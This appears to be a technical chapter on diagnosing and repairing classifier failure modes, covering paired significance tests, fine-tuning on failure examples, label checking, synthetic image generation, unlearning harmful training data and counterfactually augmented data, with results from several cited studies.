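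Ignoring the pairing wastes information. If the 80% and 89% came from two separate sets of 100 cases, a standard test would give p ≈ 0.08. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compared language models before and after fine-tuning on the same 100 questions. Pairing reduced the standard error to between 18% and 91% of its unpaired value, depending on the model. With c cases fixed and b broken out of n, the paper estimates the gain as (c − b)/n, with standard error

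√((b + c) − (c − b)²/n) / n

In the example, this gives a gain of 9 points, with an approximate 95% interval from about 1.6 to 16.4 points. The interval shows how uncertain the size of the gain is, which the p-value alone does not.

Statisticians disagree about the exact test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how several versions behave in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The exact version's false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it is conservative enough to miss some real improvements. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the two-sided p-value. In the example, that probability is 455/2¹⁵ = 0.014, so p falls from 0.035 to 0.021. The mid-p version's false alarm rate stayed below 5% in every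 scenario, although no theorem guarantees this. The *evalci* library still uses the exact test when fewer than 25 cases change. Either choice is defensible if the engineer makes it before seeing the results.

The paired test is less suitable for control cases, because a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the repair did no damage. If the snow repair broke three of the 246 photographs and fixed none, p would be 0.25, but the true breakage rate could still be as high as about 3%. It is more useful to set an acceptable loss beforehand and check whether the upper limit on the breakage rate is below it.

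### Using a small trial repair as a diagnosis

A guess about the cause of a failure mode needs its own test. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed one in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They start with a model that does well on its original test set but badly on a challenge dataset, which is built to provoke one kind of failure. They fine-tune the model on a small number of challenge examples and stop when accuracy on held-out original data has not improved for five passes through the examples. They then measure accuracy on new examples from both datasets. There are three clear outcomes, though real results may fall between them.

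| Result of the trial | Likely cause of the failure | Datasets with this result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the challenge set rises to near the original level, and original accuracy holds | The training data lacked such examples | Irrelevant phrases added to the second sentence |
| Neither accuracy changes much | The model has a weakness that more examples of this kind do not cure | Spelling errors; a first sentence much longer than the second |
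| Original accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict, for instance in how often each label occurs | Sentences about quantities; passages with a misleading last sentence |

The datasets with irrelevant phrases, spelling errors and long first sentences are altered versions of sentence pairs from MultiNLI. In one, the second sentence of every pair ended with "and true is true", which lowered accuracy although it didn't change the meaning. One of the networks, ESIM, recovered more than 90% of the lost accuracy after training on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of its original training set size. But even a version of ESIM that processed individual letters did not adapt to spelling errors. These networks are much smaller and older than current language models, so the diagnoses don't apply to language models in general.

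A successful trial can still be misleading. ESIM also overcame the dataset about quantities after 100 examples, which seems too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer more than 80% of that dataset. About a third of the second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same label. The network had probably learned rules like these, which would also explain why its accuracy on the original data fell. Similarly, a network trained on passages with a misleading last sentence could learn to ignore the last sentence. The method is also uninformative when nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, because the model can learn to always give that label.

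Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, showed that a diagnosis can change when the test cases are further from the training cases. They tested BERT on new sentence pairs about numbers, such as "lasted more than 7 years" followed by "lasted more than 2 years". BERT started at about 40% accuracy. After training on 10,000 or more of these pairs, it did well on pairs it had not seen, which by the original method would indicate a gap in the training data. They then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new sentences in that range, but stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples. They concluded that BERT had mostly memorised which numbers were larger than which, and that the fault was in the model rather than the training data.

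The result was different for sentences such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". BERT handled verbs that were missing from the repair set well, but training on simple sentences did not fully prepare it for long, complicated ones. The repair set should therefore include complicated sentences, while covering every verb matters less. Such findings make a small trial worthwhile even when it leaves the cause of the failure uncertain, provided it includes tests at several distances from the repair set.

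### Checking a repair on every possible input

A test on photographs or sentences can cover only a sample of the possible inputs. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied tasks small enough to test on every legal input. They trained Transformer Programs, small networks of the type used in language models, restricted so that software can convert what they learn into readable Python code. In the histogram task, the network receives up to seven symbols from a set of six and must state how often each one occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. This task has 335,922 legal inputs. In the sorting task, the network must put up to six symbols from a set of five in order, which gives 19,530 legal inputs.

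One histogram network got every answer right on its sampled test set. A program that searches for counterexamples then found that the network failed on seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that the network counted seven correctly but answered six. No training example had required the answer seven, so seven was not one of its possible answers.

Lee and colleagues ran a second network of the same design on all the legal inputs and found 42 failures. The network failed on all six inputs in which a symbol occurred seven times, and on 36 of the 216 in which a symbol occurred six times. Since "six" was already a possible answer, the missing label could not explain all the failures. The network failed on about one legal input in 8,000, so a random sample of 2,000 would miss every failure about 78% of the time.

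For the repair, they retrained the network from scratch, replacing 45% of the training examples with ones in which a single symbol occurred many times. They did this with five random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. All five networks answered all 335,922 inputs correctly, so within this domain the repair removed the failure mode and caused no collateral damage. The comparison is slightly incomplete because they give a full count of failures before the repair for only one seed.

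The same approach made sorting worse. The original sorting networks failed on 4 to 20 inputs, some of which were one symbol repeated six times. The table shows how many of the 19,530 inputs each network got wrong under each training recipe. The percentages are the share of targeted examples.

| Training examples | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 11.0 |
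| Many repeats, 45% | 76 | 47 | 33 | 34 | 49 | 47.8 |
| Many repeats, 15% | 262 | 85 | 62 | 31 | 67 | 101.4 |
| Many repeats, 30% | 579 | 128 | 397 | 29 | 16 | 229.8 |
| Patterns from the remaining failures, 30% | 13 | 15 | 51 | 22 | 67 | 33.6 |
| Both kinds, plus varied ordinary examples, 30% | 68 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 15.0 |
| Both kinds, plus varied ordinary examples, 50% | 1 | 22 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 11.6 |

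When 45% of examples contained many repeats, every network correctly sorted all five inputs made of six identical symbols. A test of only those inputs would have scored the repair at 100% on all five seeds, even though the average number of failures in the full count had more than quadrupled. Training on patterns from the remaining failures did not help either, and it brought back some failures on identical symbols.

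Lee and colleagues suspected that the repeated difficult examples were crowding out variety in the training data, so they kept a varied set of ordinary examples and added both kinds of difficult ones. With difficult examples at a 30% share, three seeds improved, one had the same number of failures, and another went from 13 failures to 68. One network had no failures at 30%, but the same seed had 14 when they increased the share to 50%.

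That network was the only flawless one from about 30 attempts. It is still a correct sorting network for inputs of up to six symbols, because it was checked on all of them. But anyone who uses the same recipe again should expect some failures. An engineer who picks the best of 30 repaired image classifiers can be less sure of the result, because its score may be due to the particular test images. The engineer would need to test it on a new sample to find out.

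A third task shows why the test should stay the same before and after the repair. The network had to list the symbols in an input from most to least frequent, and many of its errors involved ties. After Lee and colleagues added examples with ties, the share of completely correct answers rose from 16% to 58%. But the new network was larger, had more training data, and faced a test with more ties, so the rise can't be credited to the added examples. The amount of data can also affect accuracy. In a related experiment, raising the number of ordinary examples requested from 20,000 to 50,000 lowered the share of correct symbols from 82% to 69%. Both the old and new networks also failed on the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4. The correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the old network answered 4, 4, 1 and the new one 4, 1, 1. In both, the code showed that a correct count pushed the final choice towards the wrong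 symbol.

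## Adding examples of the failure, or removing the data behind it

The most direct repair is to train the model further on the kind of input it gets wrong. The engineer goes through five steps:

1. Collect or generate inputs that fit the description of the failure mode, and set some aside for the test.
2. Label them correctly.
3. Mix in cases that the model already handles well.
4. Fine-tune the model on the mixture.
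5. Stop according to a rule fixed in advance.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, had problems at most of these steps. They repaired Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, with 12,000 pairs of yes/no questions. The two questions in a pair were about the same photograph and differed in one detail, such as whether a car was above or below a skateboard, so they had opposite answers. A program generated the questions and answers from existing annotations. A pair counted as a failure if the model's answer to either question differed from the stored answer.

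### Wrong labels, missing controls and bad stopping rules

One of the researchers checked 100 of these failures by hand. Only 45 were clear errors by the model, while 37 had wrong labels and 18 were ambiguous. A search for errors picks out wrong labels because a right answer looks like a failure when its label is wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong and the model, independently, errs on 5% of the questions. It will make about 48 errors on correctly labelled questions, and about 48 of its right answers will be counted as errors because the labels are wrong. About half of the apparent failures will then have wrong labels.

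To filter out wrong labels, Qi and Wang had three other AI models answer each question without seeing the stored label. They kept a pair only if the majority agreed with both labels, which left a third of the failures. On the 100 hand-checked pairs, the filter rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels, but also a third of the real errors. These figures may overstate the filter's accuracy, because Qi and Wang had used the same 100 pairs to adjust it.

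The table gives the percentage of pairs the model answered correctly after different kinds of training. The "unselected" pairs were sampled without regard to whether the model failed on them, and a person labelled them. Every repair also included 12,000 general examples.

| Examples added | Held-out failures | Unselected pairs, all types | Unselected: spatial relations | Unselected: negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
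| None (original model) | 10.0 | 87.4 | 66.7 | 88.7 |
| General examples only | 9.9 | 85.3 | 60.7 | 83.3 |
| Unchecked failures | 76.0 | 80.8 | 96.2 | 37.8 |
| Checked failures | 82.8 | 92.4 | 96.8 | 79.7 |
| Checked pairs chosen at random | 73.4 | 92.0 | 96.0 | – |

Training on unchecked failures seemed to repair the model, which then got 76% of held-out failures right, but on unselected pairs it did worse than before. It had learned to answer negated questions from their wording. On negated questions about objects missing from the picture, its accuracy fell from 88% to 4%. The held-out failures didn't reveal this shortcut because their wording had the same regularities as the training failures. A simple classifier that read only the questions got 73.2% of the held-out failures right.

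Checking the labels did not fully solve the problem. Accuracy on negation still fell by nine points, apparently because only 6% of the negated questions in the repair set concerned absent objects. The last row of the table also weakens the case for the whole approach, because checked pairs chosen at random did almost as well on unselected pairs as checked failures did. The difference in a direct comparison was 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Searching for the model's errors mostly improved its score on more errors of that kind.

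The improvement on spatial relations seems to depend on the images, because it persisted on questions whose wording pointed to the wrong answer, and most of it survived paraphrasing. But on a separate set of photographs of one object under another, the share for which the model answered both yes/no questions correctly fell from 84.5% to 26.4%. The model could still choose the right caption for every one of these photographs, so the repair had damaged how it answered the questions rather than its ability to tell the scenes apart.

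General examples are included to preserve what the model can already do. When Qi and Wang left them out, the model got slightly more held-out failures right, 84.1%, but it answered "yes" far too often. On a test of whether objects were present, the share of its "yes" answers that were correct fell from 92.4% to 66.6%. Even with general examples in the mixture, accuracy on a task that required comparing two images fell from 74.3% to 49.6%, and training on the general examples alone caused the same drop. Adding examples with several images raised accuracy to 62.0% on average. The mixture should therefore include each kind of task that the engineer wants to preserve.

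A stopping rule can also fail. Before comparing training recipes, Qi and Wang registered a rule based on accuracy on held-out failures. The rule selected training on bare "yes" and "no" answers, but that training also made the model say "yes" too often, so they overrode the rule. Even a rule fixed in advance therefore has to account for control cases, as the compatibility constraint of Henn and colleagues does.

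### AdaVision: people searching for failures

AdaVision, a testing tool that Gao and colleagues built in 2022, is an early example of the whole procedure, from search to repair. A user types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool uses CLIP to find matching pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web. The user marks the tested model's output on some of them as right, wrong or off-topic. The next search combines the description with up to three of the marked images, preferably ones on which the model was confidently wrong, to find pictures that resemble known failures. Small classifiers trained on the user's marks sort the results so that likely failures come first. Once a topic has produced enough failures, GPT-3, a language model, suggests new topics when given prompts such as "List some unusual varieties of stop sign".

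Forty people with graduate-level training in the field spent 15 or 20 minutes with the tool and the same time with a version that only searched for the typed description. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. With it, 28 of them found a topic with at least eight or ten failures (depending on the task), compared with 16 using plain search. Some of these topics revealed shortcuts. For example, the classifier ViT-H/14 often called a banana on a kitchen counter a microwave, and it associated witches' hats with cauldrons.

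Gao and colleagues then compared 30 of these topics, five for each of six classes, with the clusters and captions that Domino produced automatically. For each description, they looked at the first 50 new images that matched it. The table shows how often two classifiers failed on these images.

| Images | ViT-H/14 failed (%) | ResNet-50 failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description, such as "a photo of banana" | 1.3 | 15.7 |
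| ImageNet validation images | 11.5 | 23.7 |
| Domino, captions completed by BERT | 8.6 | 20.4 |
| Domino, captions from an image-captioning model | 7.3 | 25.5 |
| AdaVision topics | 28.5 | 56.9 |

Domino looks for clusters in the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images per class, and ViT-H/14 got only about six per class wrong. With so few errors spread over five clusters, a caption can easily describe something incidental. About 62% of the captions completed by BERT and 33% of the others were nonsensical or left out the object, as in "a photo of skiing at sandal", and the table excludes them. Sensible captions could also miss the fault. For example, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images of "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". A person using AdaVision would have seen that the model got most such images right, and would have changed the description.

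The comparison somewhat favours AdaVision, because its users had already searched the collection that supplied the test images, and the researchers kept the topics with the most failures. But the topics that users found by testing only ViT-H/14 were also difficult for ResNet-50, so the failures were probably not all specific to ViT-H/14.

To repair ViT-H/14, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 20 failure images from each topic, the same 600 images used in the earlier comparison with generic training. Accuracy on new images of these topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, but about half of that gain was not specific to the failures.

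The repair also helped with failures outside the repair set. On 12 other difficult topics from the same six classes, such as curling brooms and lace sandals, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 74.7%, compared with 65.6% after generic training. The model may have learned to recognise these objects in unusual forms, or it may have become more likely to predict those six classes. Overall ImageNet accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, because the six classes are so small a share of the thousand that their gain of about five points there would raise the overall figure by only about 0.03 points.

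The researchers report training for only five steps with 16 images each, which, taken literally, would cover at most 80 of the 600 images. They chose settings that did little harm to ImageNet accuracy, and they warn that smaller models may forget more. They tried the repair on only six classes and for a single round. Repairing an object detector or a captioning model would take more work, because a user who marks an output "wrong" doesn't supply the correct box or caption to train on.

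### Generating the missing examples

If a failure mode is rare, there may be few real examples to collect. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate new examples by altering photographs from the training set. One of their classifiers detected lipstick in portraits, and some groups, such as people with red hair, were rare in the data.

The first step, failure attribution, is to find groups that are both rare and difficult. A model that can read images proposes attributes, such as hair colour and emotion, and a second model assigns a value to each photograph. A group S counts as a failure if

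|S| < ρ|D| and accuracy(S) < accuracy(D) − ε

where D is the validation set, ρ is 5% and ε is one percentage point. For the main lipstick classifier, a ResNet-18, the method selected red hair, brown skin and sad expressions.

The next step is conditional generation, in which a program extracts soft outlines from a training photograph. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, then draws a new picture along those outlines from a text prompt describing red hair, brown skin and a sad expression. The outlines preserve the pose and composition, and the new picture keeps the original label. The earlier method HiBug uses prompts without a photograph to follow, which gives less control over everything else in the picture.

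The generator sometimes makes mistakes, such as turning the background red instead of the hair. A vision-language model checks that each picture has the requested attributes and still fits its original label, and 70–80% of the pictures pass. Xu and colleagues add these to the original data and retrain the classifier from random weights. A thousand pictures take about an hour to generate and ten minutes to filter.

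Adding 1,000 generated pictures to 80,000 real ones raised accuracy on the lipstick task from 90.68% to 91.69%. HiBug reached 90.93%. Accuracy was 91.15% with the filter alone and 91.35% with the outlines alone, so both seem to help. Adding more pictures brought little or no further gain, with accuracy at 91.38% for 5,000 and 91.71% for 10,000. In a second task with ten kinds of object, adding 100 generated pictures of pink or fabric objects raised accuracy from 71.81% to 74.08%.

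The evidence of improvement on the failure modes themselves is weaker. With 10,000 generated pictures, the classifier was right on 567 of 621 people with red hair, compared with 559 before. A net gain of eight is convincing if no right answers became wrong, but 20 corrected answers and 12 new errors would give p ≈ 0.22, and retraining a network from random weights will change many answers in both directions. The classifier got about 206 more photographs right overall, so red hair accounts for little of the improvement. In the second task, accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.90% to 74.76%, which matches 72 and 77 correct out of 103.

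Xu and colleagues also used the same validation set to find the failures and judge the repair. On the lipstick task, the number of groups that met their definition of a failure fell from ten to four. Some of the original ten probably met it by chance, since the method checks many groups and one percentage point is a small margin. Those groups would tend to improve in any new training run. A better test would compare the repaired classifier with one retrained on the original data alone.

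One result does support diagnosing the failure before generating pictures. A different classifier, CLIP, did poorly on blond hair but not on red hair, although both were rare. Adding pictures of blond people raised its accuracy on that group by 5.14 points, while adding pictures of red-haired people lowered its accuracy on red hair by 0.81 points.

### When generated images help

Better-looking pictures do not necessarily make better training data. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained classifiers for 200 ImageNet classes entirely on generated pictures and tested them on real photographs. Accuracy was 45.5% with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, but 9.9% with pictures from Qwen-Image, released in 2025. Training on real photographs gave 73.0%. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures scored 97.9% on new pictures from the same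 generator, so it had learned its training data well.

Newer generators tend to produce pictures with a centred object and a plain or blurred background when given only the name of a class. They cover less of the variety in real photographs, and their fine textures are less realistic. Detailed captions written from real photographs increased the variety but did little for the textures. The effect should be milder in a repair, which mixes generated pictures with real ones. The results still support the approach in SafeFix, which takes its compositions from real photographs and uses the generator that did best in this test.

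The effect of adding generated images also depends on the amount of real data. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) describes adding 40,000 generated medical images, balanced by age and sex, to different amounts of real data. With all 58,499 real images, the classifier's average score (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.78 to 0.85, and its score on the worst of ten age-sex groups rose from 0.17 to 0.33. With only 500 real images, adding the same 40,000 made the classifier worse, because generated images outnumbered real ones by 80 to 1.

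The generator can also have too few examples to learn from. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) examines GANs, an older kind of image generator, trained on the few available pictures of a rare class. Below a threshold somewhere between 20 and 50 pictures per class, adding GAN-generated pictures increased the classifier's bias. Yet engineers would most like to generate more examples of a failure when they have so few. SafeFix avoids this problem by using a generator already trained on a very large collection, but such generators may have learned little about specialised subjects. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports limited gains on images of physical trauma, possibly because the generated pictures added few difficult cases. Gains were also limited on another specialised dataset with 2,000 real images per class, so scarcity was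 probably not the only cause.

Generated pictures clearly helped in *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026), where the task is to recognise medical conditions from faces. They raised average accuracy per class from 64.0% to 69.4% in one comparison over three training runs. The researchers checked for generated pictures that duplicated test images and found none.

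Generated pictures can introduce a new shortcut if they appear in only some classes, because every generator leaves faint traces that a network can detect. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) documents this in a model that had real images for its newest classes and only generated ones for the rest. The model tended to assign any real photograph to one of the newest classes. An engineer who generates snowy pictures of cars should therefore generate pictures of the other vehicles too.

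*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) describes a way to choose which pictures to generate. The engineer varies several features of a scene at once, such as lighting and viewpoint, in a small, balanced set of test pictures. Five features with two settings each have 32 combinations, but a well-chosen set of eight can show which features raise the model's loss most, provided the features do not interact strongly. The engineer then generates training data for those features. In tests on simple artificial scenes, this worked much better than adding no generated data, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the pictures well and how much came from having more of them.

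### Forgetting the data that caused the failure

Sometimes the cause of a failure is an example that should not have been in the training data. Tanno and colleagues look for such examples and make the model forget them. Let D be the training data, F a set of collected failures, and C some part of D. They measure the harm done by C as

r(C) = log p(F | D without C) − log p(F | D)

where p(F | D) is the probability that a model trained on D gives to the correct answers in F. If r(C) is positive, the model would have done better on the failures without C.

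Computing this directly would mean training a new model for every possible C. Bayes' rule provides a shortcut in the ordinary sense of the word:

p(θ | D without C) ∝ p(θ | D) / p(C | θ)

Here p(θ | D) is the plausibility of the weights θ given the training data. Removing C amounts to dividing by the probability that those weights give to C. From this, Tanno and colleagues derive an approximation that needs only one extra round of training. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the failures, with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to limit the changes, and see which training examples the copy now finds less likely. For a single training example z,

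r(z) ≈ log p(z | θ̂) − log p(z | θ̂₊)

where θ̂ is the original set of weights and θ̂₊ the fine-tuned set. If the probability of an example's label falls from 0.9 to 0.3, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. The example conflicts with the correct answers to the failures and is a candidate for removal. If the probability rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the score is slightly negative.

To make the model forget the worst examples, they look for weights that maximise

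−log p(C | θ) − (N/2) Σⱼ Iⱼ (θⱼ − θ̂ⱼ)²

The first term rewards the model for giving a low probability to the labels in C. The second is the EWC penalty, where N is the number of training examples and Iⱼ estimates the importance of weight j in the original training. Because the first term can grow without limit, the procedure also needs a stopping rule. The researchers decided when to stop by measuring accuracy on the failures they had used to search for causes.

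They tested the search on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, after swapping some training labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 or cats and dogs. They used half of the resulting test errors to search for causes and kept the other half to check whether the repair generalised. Their method found the wrong labels faster than earlier methods. Removing the suspected examples and fine-tuning on the rest also gave the largest gains on the held-out errors, with little loss on images the model had classified correctly. For digits, removing about 1,000 of the 3,000 training examples worked better than removing only those with swapped labels, so other examples must have been harmful too.

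An obvious defect in the data is not always the cause of a failure. In another test, Tanno and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the training images in four classes. Removing all the noisy images corrected few errors. Their method mostly selected other images for removal, many of them ambiguous, such as badly written digits. Removing these corrected more errors.

The forgetting step was less successful than the search. On both datasets, forgetting corrected more failures than an earlier deletion method, by five points on CIFAR-10. But the researchers treated ordinary fine-tuning on the cleaned data as the upper limit for both methods, and forgetting came close to that limit only on the digits. The search requires access to all the training data, so an engineer who has completed it can usually fine-tune on the cleaned data instead. Forgetting is mainly useful when fine-tuning would take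 too long.

Removal suits failures that come from wrong or misleading examples. It can't help a classifier that fails on snow because its training data contain almost none. When the failure is a shortcut learned from correctly labelled data, removal can also discard most of the training set. In Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, balancing the four groups by deletion would leave 224 of the 4,795 training images.

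## Training on counterfactual pairs

An engineer can make counterfactual pairs by editing copies of correctly labelled examples that share a shortcut, instead of deleting those examples. If the edit changes the correct label, the model should learn that the edited part matters and that the unchanged part alone doesn't determine the label. If the correct label stays the same, the model should learn to ignore whatever changed.

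Joshi and He (2021) give an example of a *label-flipping pair* in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. One sentence describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza. The statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the statement contradict the first sentence. Training on both versions should make a classifier compare the verbs, because shared words such as "lady" don't help it guess the label.

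A *cue-changing pair* for Waterbirds could be a waterbird on water and the same bird pasted onto a forest. Both pictures keep the label "waterbird", so the classifier should learn to ignore the background. Images can also form label-flipping pairs. For example, erasing the bird but keeping the water changes the label to "not a waterbird". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) uses both kinds of edit. However, changing backgrounds can push a model towards a different shortcut.

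### What people edited, and what changed

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the opinion, and therefore the label, of 2,500 film reviews. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. In one review, "one of the worst ever scenes" became one of the "wildest", and 3 stars became 8. Other workers put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. Editing a review took about five minutes.

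The workers also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset with the same task and labels as MultiNLI. They changed either the first or the second sentence so that the pair fit each of the other two labels in turn. Other workers checked the results, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models trained on either 3,400 original reviews or 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited copies. The Bi-LSTM, an older kind of network, started from random weights, while BERT had already learned from a large body of text.

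| Network and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, originals | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| Bi-LSTM, pairs | 81.5 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 68.7 | 86.2 |
| BERT, originals | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, pairs | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The largest gains are on new edited reviews, but these reviews came from the same editing process as the training edits. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence because nobody had edited those texts. A simple linear classifier trained only on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Workers had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data the words appeared with both labels and lost their influence.

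The results for sentence pairs were more mixed. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 8,300 pairs, of which 6,600 were edited, and compared it with BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The edits raised accuracy on pairs with an edited first sentence from 44.6% to 64.6%, but accuracy on original pairs fell from 77.8% to 73.5%. The edits also weakened a known shortcut, which is to predict the label from the second sentence alone. A classifier given only that sentence should do little better than chance, but after training on ordinary pairs it labelled 60.2% of original pairs correctly. Training with the edits reduced this to 44.0%, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. None of these tests used sentence pairs from another source.

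### The same amount of ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, supplied that test. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on three sets:

- the 8,300 pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, originals and edits together
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, sampled five times
- the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited

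Each round of training consisted of 20 runs with different settings. The networks were then tested on about 20,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI, which draws on ten sources of text.

Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but the result was no better than training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because an edited copy repeats most of its original. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, in which case editing saves no time either.

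The networks trained with edited and ordinary pairs performed similarly on most tests of particular weaknesses. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which doesn't change the correct label. On this test, the network trained on the 1,700 originals plus the edits did worse than both the one trained on ordinary pairs and the one trained on the originals alone, so adding the edits had made it less robust.

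Joshi and He ran a similar comparison on MultiNLI and found that the value of edits depends on the model. BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% with ordinary data, a negligible difference. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% with ordinary data. It was pretrained on more text, so it could probably learn from ordinary examples much of what the edits were meant to teach.

### Why a model neglects what nobody edits

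Joshi and He explain these results with a linear model. A simplified version uses film reviews with two sound features and one shortcut. Let a be +1 if the adjectives are favourable and −1 if unfavourable. Let b be +1 if the reviewer reports watching the film twice and −1 if the reviewer reports walking out. The shortcut s is +1 for a romance and −1 for a horror film. Suppose workers edit only adjectives.

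| Review | a | b | s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, positive | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Its edited copy | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Original, negative | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Its edited copy | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The model predicts the label with a weighted sum of the three features. The smallest weights that fit the two originals are 1/3 for each feature, so the model relies partly on genre. The smallest weights that fit all four reviews are 1 for a and 0 for both b and s. Training with the edits stops the model from using the shortcut s, but also from using b, which behaves exactly like s in these data. A reviewer might watch a documentary (s = 0) twice (b = +1) and use no telling adjectives (a = 0) in the review. The model trained without edits gives this review a score of 1/3, which is correctly positive. The model trained with edits gives it 0, which favors neither label.

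Real features are noisy, so neglecting one also costs accuracy on ordinary cases. In the full model, each feature has an average of +μ or −μ, depending on the label, plus random noise with variance 1. The values of μ² for the two sound features add up to 1, and the shortcut's μ² is also 1. Let m be the part that belongs to the edited feature. At test time the shortcut becomes pure noise, and the error is the mean squared difference from the predictions of an ideal model that uses only the sound features:

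error without edits = 1/6

error with edits to one feature = 1/2 − m/(1 + m)

The edits reduce the error from 0.17 to 0.07 if the edited feature carries three quarters of the sound signal, but increase it to 0.30 if the feature carries one quarter. The break-even point is m = 1/2. Joshi and He put it at about 0.77, but one step of their proof treats the two sound features as uncorrelated, although both depend on the label. The formula above includes that correlation. Their conclusion that incomplete edits can be worse than none still holds after this correction.

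### How far one kind of edit reaches

Joshi and He then sorted the real SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 originals and 700 edited copies, and the comparison set had 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent on fresh edits of each type, averaged over five samples of the data.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
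|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.1 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| Word replaced | 81.8 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Words inserted | 71.1 | 79.0 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 68.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.2 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

Training on single-word replacements raised accuracy by nearly seven points on new edits of that type but by only one to three points on the others. Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions and deletions but lowered it on other types. Accuracy on negation fell by nine points, although that test had only 80 examples. Training on phrase replacements improved accuracy slightly on every type, probably because the category covers many kinds of change.

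The evidence that training on one type of edit lowers accuracy on other types is weaker than the evidence that it fails to raise it. In the main experiment, which used a single sample, training on replaced words did worse than training on ordinary data on all five other types, but the table shows that this result did not hold across samples. The harm also nearly disappeared, and the benefits shrank, when edits made up 10% of a set of 7,000 pairs. No type of edit then lowered accuracy on any test by more than 1.5 points.

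With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the set covered more types of edit. Adding more edits of the usual mixture did not have the same effect. Those edits beat ordinary data only in sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, apparently because workers kept making the same kinds of change.

The variety of the edits limits how far the repair generalizes. Before collecting edits, an engineer should list the ways the label could change and ask for examples of each. It also makes sense to hold out one or two of these types for testing. If the model improves on the types in the repair set but not on the held-out types, the repair has taught it some of the right features but left the rest of the failure mode in place.

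### Edits that strengthen a shortcut

Many workers contradicted a sentence by adding "not", which is the easiest way to do it. Negation words were already linked to the label "contradiction" in both SNLI and MultiNLI, and the edits strengthened that link. Joshi and He tested RoBERTa on MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. Its accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training with edits. On the test with "and false is not true", accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%, which would explain what Huang and colleagues had found.

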